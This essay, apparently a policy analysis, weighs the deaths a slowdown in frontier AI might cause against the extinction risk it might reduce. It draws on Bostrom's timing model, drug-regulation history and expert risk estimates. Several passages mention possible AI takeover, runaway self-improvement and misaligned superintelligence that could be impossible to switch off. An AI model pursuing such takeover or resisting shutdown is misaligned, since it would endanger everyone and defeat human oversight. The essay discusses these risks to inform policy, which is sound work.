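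The same thing could happen among perfectly consistent people if those in charge keep changing. For a woman of 50, with a 20 percent launch risk and safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait was about 9.5 years. Her risk of death rises as she ages, which eventually makes waiting too dangerous. If a new person of 50 took over the decision every year, the decision-maker's risk of death would never rise, and the wait would last about 18 years, until the launch risk was 3 percent.

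If healthy 20-year-olds always decided when to launch, the launch would never happen. Each would want to wait about 24 years, until she was older and needed the treatment, but by then another 20-year-old would be deciding.

Most governments have members older than that, and Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

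### Lost momentum

Investors could also end AI development without any ban. In November 2026, two writers on LessWrong took nearly opposite views of this danger.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, and the other is the growth of investment. Investment depends on debt prices and the mood of the market, and would be difficult to restart once it stopped. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", leaving only Moore's law. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

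Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if people stopped AI development, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares the opposing view to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She also questions why people today should trust themselves so much more than their successors.

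wolajacy's premises do not quite lead to the conclusion. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as today's largest projects use. If investment and better chips together quadruple that power every year, it takes 3.3 years to get there. If investment stops growing and the cost of computing halves every two years, it takes 13.3. The lost momentum causes a ten-year delay, during which about 8 percent of people alive today would die. That is a heavy loss, but it isn't foreclosure. The wait would be longer if falling investment also slowed the improvement of chips, as it might.

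According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, share prices fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia. wolajacy cites the crisis as evidence of how little it takes to alarm investors, and it is also evidence that a government may step in to restore their confidence.

Sales of existing models could also fund some investment in chips and data centres during a pause. An interview write-up by Reed describes a "product overhang" large enough to last for years.

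Even a crash can leave useful things behind. An essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) applies to AI the economist Carlota Perez's theory that investment manias are a normal part of technological revolutions. Britain kept its railways after the mania of the 1840s collapsed, and the undersea cables from the internet boom of the 1990s later carried mobile and cloud services. AI chips become outdated within several years, but the buildings, power connections and trained engineers would remain useful for longer.

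### Technologies that stopped, and whether they restarted

History offers some support to both writers:

| Technology | What stopped it | What happened next | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists' own moratorium, 1974 | Scientists agreed to resume after about seven months | They had arranged a meeting to settle safety rules |
| US funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous | Government pause, 2014 | Funding resumed after three years, and a new order restricted it in 2025 | Officials created a review process, then lost confidence in the controls |
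| Japan's nuclear reactors | The Fukushima accident, 2011 | The first reactor restarted under new rules in 2015 | The reactors already existed and Japan needed the power |
| New nuclear reactors in the United States | High costs, and an accident in 1979 | Regulators approved construction in 2012, for the first time since 1978 | Government support made building attractive again |
| Civilian supersonic flight over the United States | A ban on sonic booms, 1973 | The president ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025 | Engineers had found ways to make the booms quieter |
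| Crewed Moon landings | Budget cuts in 1970, which made the 1972 landing the last | None yet | The political race was over and the flights made no money |
| Human reproductive cloning | National bans from the 1990s on | Bans remain | Moral objections are strong and demand is weak |

The shortest stoppages had an agreed test for resuming, or idle equipment that its owners wanted to use. A pause in AI would also leave such equipment idle, and it could include an agreed test. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. This is weak evidence about a long pause, because the models were already finished and Anthropic had strong reasons to want them back on sale.

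Cloning is a poor comparison for AI. Few people want to clone themselves, and a country that allows it gains no military advantage. An AI ban would be much harder to maintain if one rival government believed it could win a war by cheating.

Nuclear power and the Moon landings are better evidence for wolajacy's view. Both were spectacular technologies with powerful supporters, and both lost momentum although the United States banned neither. Nuclear reactors also show that a useful technology can stall for decades if building it becomes slow and expensive.

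These cases are all too recent to prove that a stoppage can last forever, so Grace's claim about permanence holds up fairly well. Her argument is less comforting to people alive now, because about a third of them would die during a gap as long as the 34 years between American reactor approvals. The cases are also only a selection, so the share that restarted would not be a reliable value for *h*.

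### Another catastrophe first

A delay also leaves more time for something other than AI to destroy civilisation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares this danger with the benefit of extra safety work. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point.

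Natural disasters add very little to the risk of delaying superintelligence. Using Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds about 0.0001 percentage points. Human-made risks are much larger. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats apart from AI add up to roughly 9 percent for the century, or 0.09 points a year. Even if superintelligence could remove all of that risk, a year of delay spent on safety work would reduce risk by about eleven times as much as it added.

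McAleese acknowledges that his figure of one point a year is very uncertain. The conclusion would change if safety work achieved a twelfth as much, or if other dangers grew twelvefold. Those dangers could grow that much, since AI short of superintelligence may help people make biological weapons or destabilise relations between nuclear powers. More advanced AI might have helped control these threats.

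A disaster can matter to people alive now even if it is not existential. In a reply to readers, Bostrom mentioned nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a general breakdown of order. A war that killed a billion people and set AI back by fifty years would delay the benefits for humanity, but most of today's adults would not live to see them.

### Pauses that achieve less than they promise

A pause can also end on time and still fail. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, and they fall into four broad groups:

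- **Development continues elsewhere.** Researchers move to less careful companies or countries, signatories cheat on an agreement, or an exemption for national security shifts the work to the military.
- **The restart is more dangerous.** Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps forward when it ends, and people have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.
- **The campaign backfires.** If a pause comes too early, or people ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop listening. Companies might close ranks against safety researchers, and some campaigners might become violent.
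- **Society pays in other ways.** Box-ticking crowds out real safety work, a recession makes politics more bitter, or governments build a surveillance system to enforce the ban and never dismantle it.

Most of these failures reduce *b*, and some could make it negative. If a pause lowers the risk by half a percentage point instead of two, the highest acceptable *h* at 20 percent risk falls from 1.9 percent to nearly zero, because that reduction barely makes up for the people who die during the year.

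The list is useful for designing a pause, but it gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several items concern campaigns for a pause and could happen even if no pause followed. Bostrom also says that such campaigns might have good effects, including more money for safety research.

### Longer lives without frontier AI

People who would have died during a delay could survive it if ordinary medicine kept them alive longer. Bostrom tests this in his timing model by changing the death rate when AGI becomes available but has not yet been launched.

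In one set of results, the yearly risk of death drops from 1/40 to 1/1,400, the rate he expects after a successful launch. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because he assumes the most useful safety work happens early. People who discount the future less would wait longer, particularly if the launch still looked very dangerous. In another set, the yearly risk of death doubles to 1/20, and the best pause gets modestly shorter.

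The effects are easier to see in the simpler version of his model, where safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. With a 3 percent discount rate and life after launch twice as good, the best waits are:

| Yearly risk of death before launch | Initial launch risk 20% | Initial launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | None | 3.4 years |
| 1/40 | None | 6.7 years |
| 1/1,400 | 5.4 years | 14.1 years |
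| 1/1,400, with a 1.5% discount rate | 10.7 years | 19.4 years |

Bostrom points out that people who no longer died would still have a reason to launch AI eventually if life afterwards would be much better, they were somewhat impatient, and safety work kept making a launch safer.

One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live longer without AGI. This is a real gap, but a small chance of a breakthrough would not change his results much. In his basic model with a 20 percent launch risk and no discounting, the best wait is 8 months. A 10 percent chance that the risk of death falls immediately to 1/1,400 without superintelligence extends the wait to about 18 months, and a 50 percent chance extends it to about 7 years. Using real death rates has a larger effect than either, extending the wait to about 9.5 years without any breakthrough.

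Current evidence does not justify a high probability. The drug rapamycin has repeatedly extended the lives of mice in experiments, but no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people. The United Nations expects life expectancy to rise by only about four years over the next three decades. Progress would have to be about seven times faster for remaining life expectancy to stop shrinking as people get older. Bostrom also expects that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they will rise, because weapons can spread faster than treatments can get through trials.

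More modest progress would still help. A better heart drug could carry an 80-year-old through a two-year pause without doing anything about ageing.

### Cryonics

Cryonics companies cool people to about −196 °C soon after legal death, hoping that future medicine can repair and revive them. If this works, cryonics would let the patient who died of pulmonary fibrosis in August 2032, five months before the cure, receive the benefit late instead of forfeiting it.

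Nobody has revived a person, or any other mammal, from this state. Scientists have cooled rat kidneys to such temperatures, rewarmed them and transplanted them successfully, but a human brain is far larger and more delicate, and it would also have to keep whatever stores a person's memories and character. In his reply to readers, Bostrom said there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades. He gave no number, and added that hardly anyone signs up. Companies have preserved several hundred people, while about 62 million die every year.

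Even a small chance of revival slightly weakens a dying person's reason to want AI launched sooner. For the 80-year-old man with heart disease, a year's delay had to lower a 20 percent launch risk by 8.8 percentage points to be in his interest. A 5 percent chance that cryonics would save him would reduce that threshold to 8.3 points, and a 50 percent chance would reduce it to 4.1.

The value for money is just as uncertain. If preserving someone cost $80,000 and had a 5 percent chance of working, each life saved would cost $1.6 million, well below the $10 million or more at which US agencies value a life. If the chance were 0.1 percent, each life saved would cost $80 million. A government could offer to pay for preservation to compensate people who might die during a slowdown, but it could not honestly tell them which figure was closer to the truth.

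Cryonics also depends on companies staying in business for as long as their patients are frozen. Nearly everyone the first companies froze in the late 1960s and early 1970s thawed when the money ran out. If a company has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its patients have a 98 percent chance of staying frozen through a two-year pause, but only a 37 percent chance of staying frozen for a century. Under a permanent ban on advanced AI, they would also need human scientists to work out how to revive them.

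## Testing the claim that slowing AI kills

Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, so almost everyone who dies during a delay can never receive treatments developed later. An early version of the argument that slowing AI kills these people was about ageing and did not mention AI.

### From a dragon to a manifesto

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a dragon that eats thousands of old people every day. For centuries everyone accepts this, and the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. When engineers propose a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality tells a public meeting that killing it would undermine human dignity. The engineers win the argument, and twelve years later their missile kills the dragon. The king is heartbroken, because an earlier start would have saved millions of people.

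The dragon in Bostrom's fable, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005, stands for ageing. He argues that research on ageing is urgent because "time equals life, at a rate of approximately 70 lives per minute". That is about 100,000 lives a day, or 37 million a year. He writes that if the cure takes 25 years instead of 24, more people will die in the extra year than live in Canada.

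The story also contains an argument for waiting. A week before the planned launch, the missile is ready, and firing it that night would save 700,000 people. The king refuses and orders the engineers to check everything again, because a miss would set the project back by about four years. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean about 146 million deaths, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by half a percentage point. In his list of lessons, Bostrom faults the king for starting late but not for this choice.

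Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. TechRadar quotes him as writing that AI could fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". But accidents and war together cause only about 5 percent of deaths, so most of the lives at stake must depend on medicine. He described medicine as being in the "stone age", according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

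404 Media quotes Andreessen as writing, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He goes on to call deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, "a form of murder", but a count of deaths does not by itself establish blame.

404 Media accused him of fighting a straw man. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he would say about the lives AI might end. The straw man objection has weakened since, because people now propose slowing the general models that scientists use.

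Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from April 2026, disputes the claim that slowing AI kills. Its host, Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer, explains that if superintelligence can cure the disease, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die". His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that it cannot cure cancer in the way its makers have described. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay on pacing, wolajacy took the other side, reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to warn that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Even if that were true of never building superintelligence, it would not follow that a delay of a year or two kills anyone.

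### Four things that must be true

For a slowdown to cause more deaths than it prevents, four things must be true:

1. The AI would have produced a treatment.
2. Patients would have received the treatment sooner.
3. Some group of people would have lived longer because of it.
4. Faster development would not have caused even more deaths in other ways.

The word "any" in Andreessen's sentence covers very different policies, and they do not all pass:

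| | Slower frontier training | Restrictions on medical AI | Later release of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would have produced a treatment | Plausible, but a forecast | True of some existing tools | Researchers can test it |
| Patients would have received it sooner | Partly true | Often true | Rarely true of new drugs |
| A particular group would have lived longer | Probably, but nobody could say who | Sometimes clear | Probably few people |
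| Faster development would not have caused more deaths | Very uncertain | Usually true | Depends on misuse |

**Slower frontier training.** Experts disagree about whether the next few generations of models would produce major treatments. Angelo (2026) reports in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that in March the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly called AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. This was before the rapid progress of the summer, so his remark is weak evidence about models due in 2027. Pierson, the computer scientist with a high risk of cancer, writes in The Atlantic that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of the laboratories do.

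Some of the hopes people cite also concern specialised tools that a slowdown would not restrict. One example is AlphaFold, which Hassabis says will one day cure cancer, according to The Argument.

Patients might get some treatments sooner under a slowdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use less of their computing power to make models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Hospitals and drug companies could then use today's models more than twice as much, though they would wait longer for better ones. This would help only if they are short of computing power, and many may have a greater shortage of staff who know how to use the models.

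Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. How many lives this slowdown saved would therefore depend heavily on what governments did next.

People who oppose an American pause because China would quickly build the same AI cannot also blame the pause for many years of deaths. This objection is common, and according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury's position is that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If Chinese companies would reach the same capability six months later, an American pause would delay a treatment by about six months, however long the pause lasted. American patients might wait longer if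 the treatment went on sale only in China.

Some proposals would not slow AI for now. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Those tools would delay a treatment only if someone used them.

The claim that slowing AI kills is strongest for restrictions on medical AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening. If a government banned such software for a year, the women who might lose out would be easy to identify, because they are the ones due for screening that year. Some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, so the ban would cause far fewer deaths than missed cancers. But a program that reads mammograms cannot take control of other computer systems, so there is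 little danger to weigh against the benefit.

General models that answer questions about biology are a harder case. Anthropic's block on biology questions in Fable 5 hindered cancer researchers, but also anyone hoping to make a bioweapon. If the block lasted a few weeks and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, it probably caused few deaths. Preventing even one engineered pandemic could save far more lives.

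The claim that slowing AI kills best fits a ban on cancer-screening software, which hardly anyone in the debate over AI's pace is asking for.

**Later release of a finished model.** A company can let outside chemists test a model before its release, which leaves less guesswork about what it can do. If the model proved good at designing drugs, the company could give trusted laboratories early access and avoid most of the loss from delaying release. Otherwise, a six-week delay would make little difference to most new drugs, which can easily wait longer than that for a place in a trial.

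Medical advice reaches people much faster than drugs do. A better chatbot might persuade a man with chest pain to call an ambulance today, without first going through a clinical trial. Delaying its release could therefore cause deaths immediately, but only among people whom the new model would have helped and existing models would not.

### What drug approval shows about delay

Drug regulators have faced a similar trade-off for decades. If they approve a drug too early, patients may die from its side effects, and their families can find out why. Patients also die of their existing disease when a good drug is approved too late, and few of their families learn that a treatment existed. Critics of drug regulation call these victims the "invisible graveyard". In the Center for Humane Technology episode, Harris also connects the phrase with people who want faster AI.

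In 1985, the policy analyst Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that had approved drugs sooner. He estimated that American delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. His ranges are wide because he had to assume so much. His article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation.

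The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues later studied an actual change in the speed of drug review. From 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, which made reviews much faster. The economists estimated the value of earlier sales to patients and companies, then converted it into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life.

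Converting money into years of life is much less direct than counting deaths. Still, both studies suggest that drug reviews were too slow at the time, though neither implies that the FDA should have stopped reviewing drugs. Much of the gain after 1992 came from more reviewers, and AI companies could likewise shorten a safety delay by paying for more evaluators.

The painkiller Vioxx shows the danger of relying too much on such averages. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44 percent of such cases are fatal, which suggests 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. That is several times the casualties Gieringer thought a decade of extra caution would prevent.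 A large trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, so waiting another 18 months might have prevented most of the harm.

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, shows how delay can lead to deaths. European regulators gave it a favourable opinion in July 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted pilot programmes before wider use. It had some reason to be careful, because earlier trials had found more meningitis among vaccinated children and more deaths among vaccinated girls. The pilots did not confirm either danger, and the WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. In the pilot areas, deaths from causes other than injury eventually fell by 13 percent among children eligible by age for the vaccine.

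Modelling suggests that the vaccine saves one child for about every 200 who receive it. That implies about 5,000 deaths for every million children who could have received it each year but did not. Multiplying that figure by the number of children at risk would overstate the deaths the vaccine could have prevented, because the manufacturer could not have supplied every child in Africa at once.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, shows how delay can save lives. Its American distributor applied for approval in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, partly because she had read reports of nerve damage. By the time doctors in other countries realised the drug caused severe birth defects, it had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and about 40 percent of them died soon after birth. The United States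 had 17 known cases, mostly because doctors had handed out samples.

West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had about 5,000 cases. At that rate, the United States would have had around 16,000, and about 6,500 of those babies would have died.

### Why AI is not like a drug

Unlike the painkiller Vioxx, which mainly endangered people who took it and which doctors could stop prescribing, a misaligned superintelligence could kill people who had never used it and might be impossible to switch off. The worst drug disasters have killed tens of thousands of people, while an AI catastrophe could kill more than eight billion and prevent every later cure.

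Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide protected Americans partly because other countries sold the drug. She was worried about nerve damage, not birth defects, and Americans learned of those from babies born elsewhere. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no country would be left to learn from the mistake. A country that waited while its rivals launched one would not be safe either, so with AI it would take a worldwide agreement to get the protection that Americans got from waiting in 1960.

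Regulators can also learn from their record. After hundreds of approvals, economists can estimate whether reviews are usually too fast or too slow, and officials can adjust them. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, because nobody has launched one before.

The comparison can also make a slowdown look less harmful than it is. When the FDA is slow, it usually delays one drug at a time, and patients can sometimes take another. Slower frontier AI might delay many treatments at once if they all depended on the same advance. The victims would also be harder to count. Researchers can compare a country that approved a drug early with one that approved it late, but if every country slowed AI together, they would have no faster country to use for comparison.

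### The opposite slogan

The claim that speeding up AI kills needs an equally strict test. Faster development would have to make a catastrophe more likely, not just make it happen sooner. The extra deaths would also have to outnumber the lives that earlier treatments saved.

Many experts think AI could kill everyone. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent.

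Trent regards such warnings as marketing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence against this. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

These figures do not show that speed is the problem. The survey question was about AI in general, and it covered losing power as well as dying. The same is true of Irving's 50 percent estimate. If the risk were that high at any speed, slowing down would only postpone the deaths.

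Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, makes a claim closer to the slogan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as saying there is a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. One of his reasons is that if China stole a superintelligence halfway through its development, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. If he is right, moving fast adds danger because it removes the chance to stop.

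Even Christiano's figure needs another one beside it, the risk at a slower pace. With about 8.3 billion people alive, every tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk is worth 8.3 million expected deaths:

| Risk at full speed | Fall in risk from a year's delay | Expected deaths prevented by the delay | Expected deaths from later treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 8.3 million | 15.3 million |
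| 20% | 2 points | 166 million | 12.4 million |
| 50% | 5 points | 415 million | 7.8 million |

The last column multiplies the middle estimate of 15.5 million deaths from a year's delay by the chance that AI goes well. In every row, a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. On those assumptions, slowing AI causes more deaths than it prevents when the risk is 1 percent, but prevents far more than it causes when the risk is 20 or 50 percent. If safety work achieved nothing, slowing down would lead to more deaths in every row, although delaying a catastrophe would also give people an extra year to live.

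Katja Grace writes that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" beside those of too little. Her claim is roughly right for someone who puts the risk from AI at 50 percent and expects safety work to succeed, or who gives great weight to future generations, but it is too strong for someone who counts only living people and puts the risk at 1 percent.

The claim that speeding up AI kills is too broad, like Andreessen's slogan. Faster development of software that reads mammograms would probably save lives. Releasing a chatbot a month early might lead to deaths if criminals could misuse it, but it would make little difference to the danger from a more powerful, unreleased model inside the company. The claim is most plausible for training frontier models, particularly when AI is building its own successors.

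### What is left of each claim

Andreessen's version of the claim is false as written, because some slowdowns would cause no deaths. But a slowdown will lead to deaths if it delays a treatment that patients need and that only more capable AI could provide. Millions of people could die because of a year's delay, even if nobody ever learned who they were.

The opposite claim, that speeding up AI kills, holds if slower development would give people time to make AI safer and they would use it. Faster development would then raise everyone's risk of death, including that of the patients it was supposed to save. The expected number of deaths could easily be higher than from a delay, even if the most likely outcome was that nobody died.
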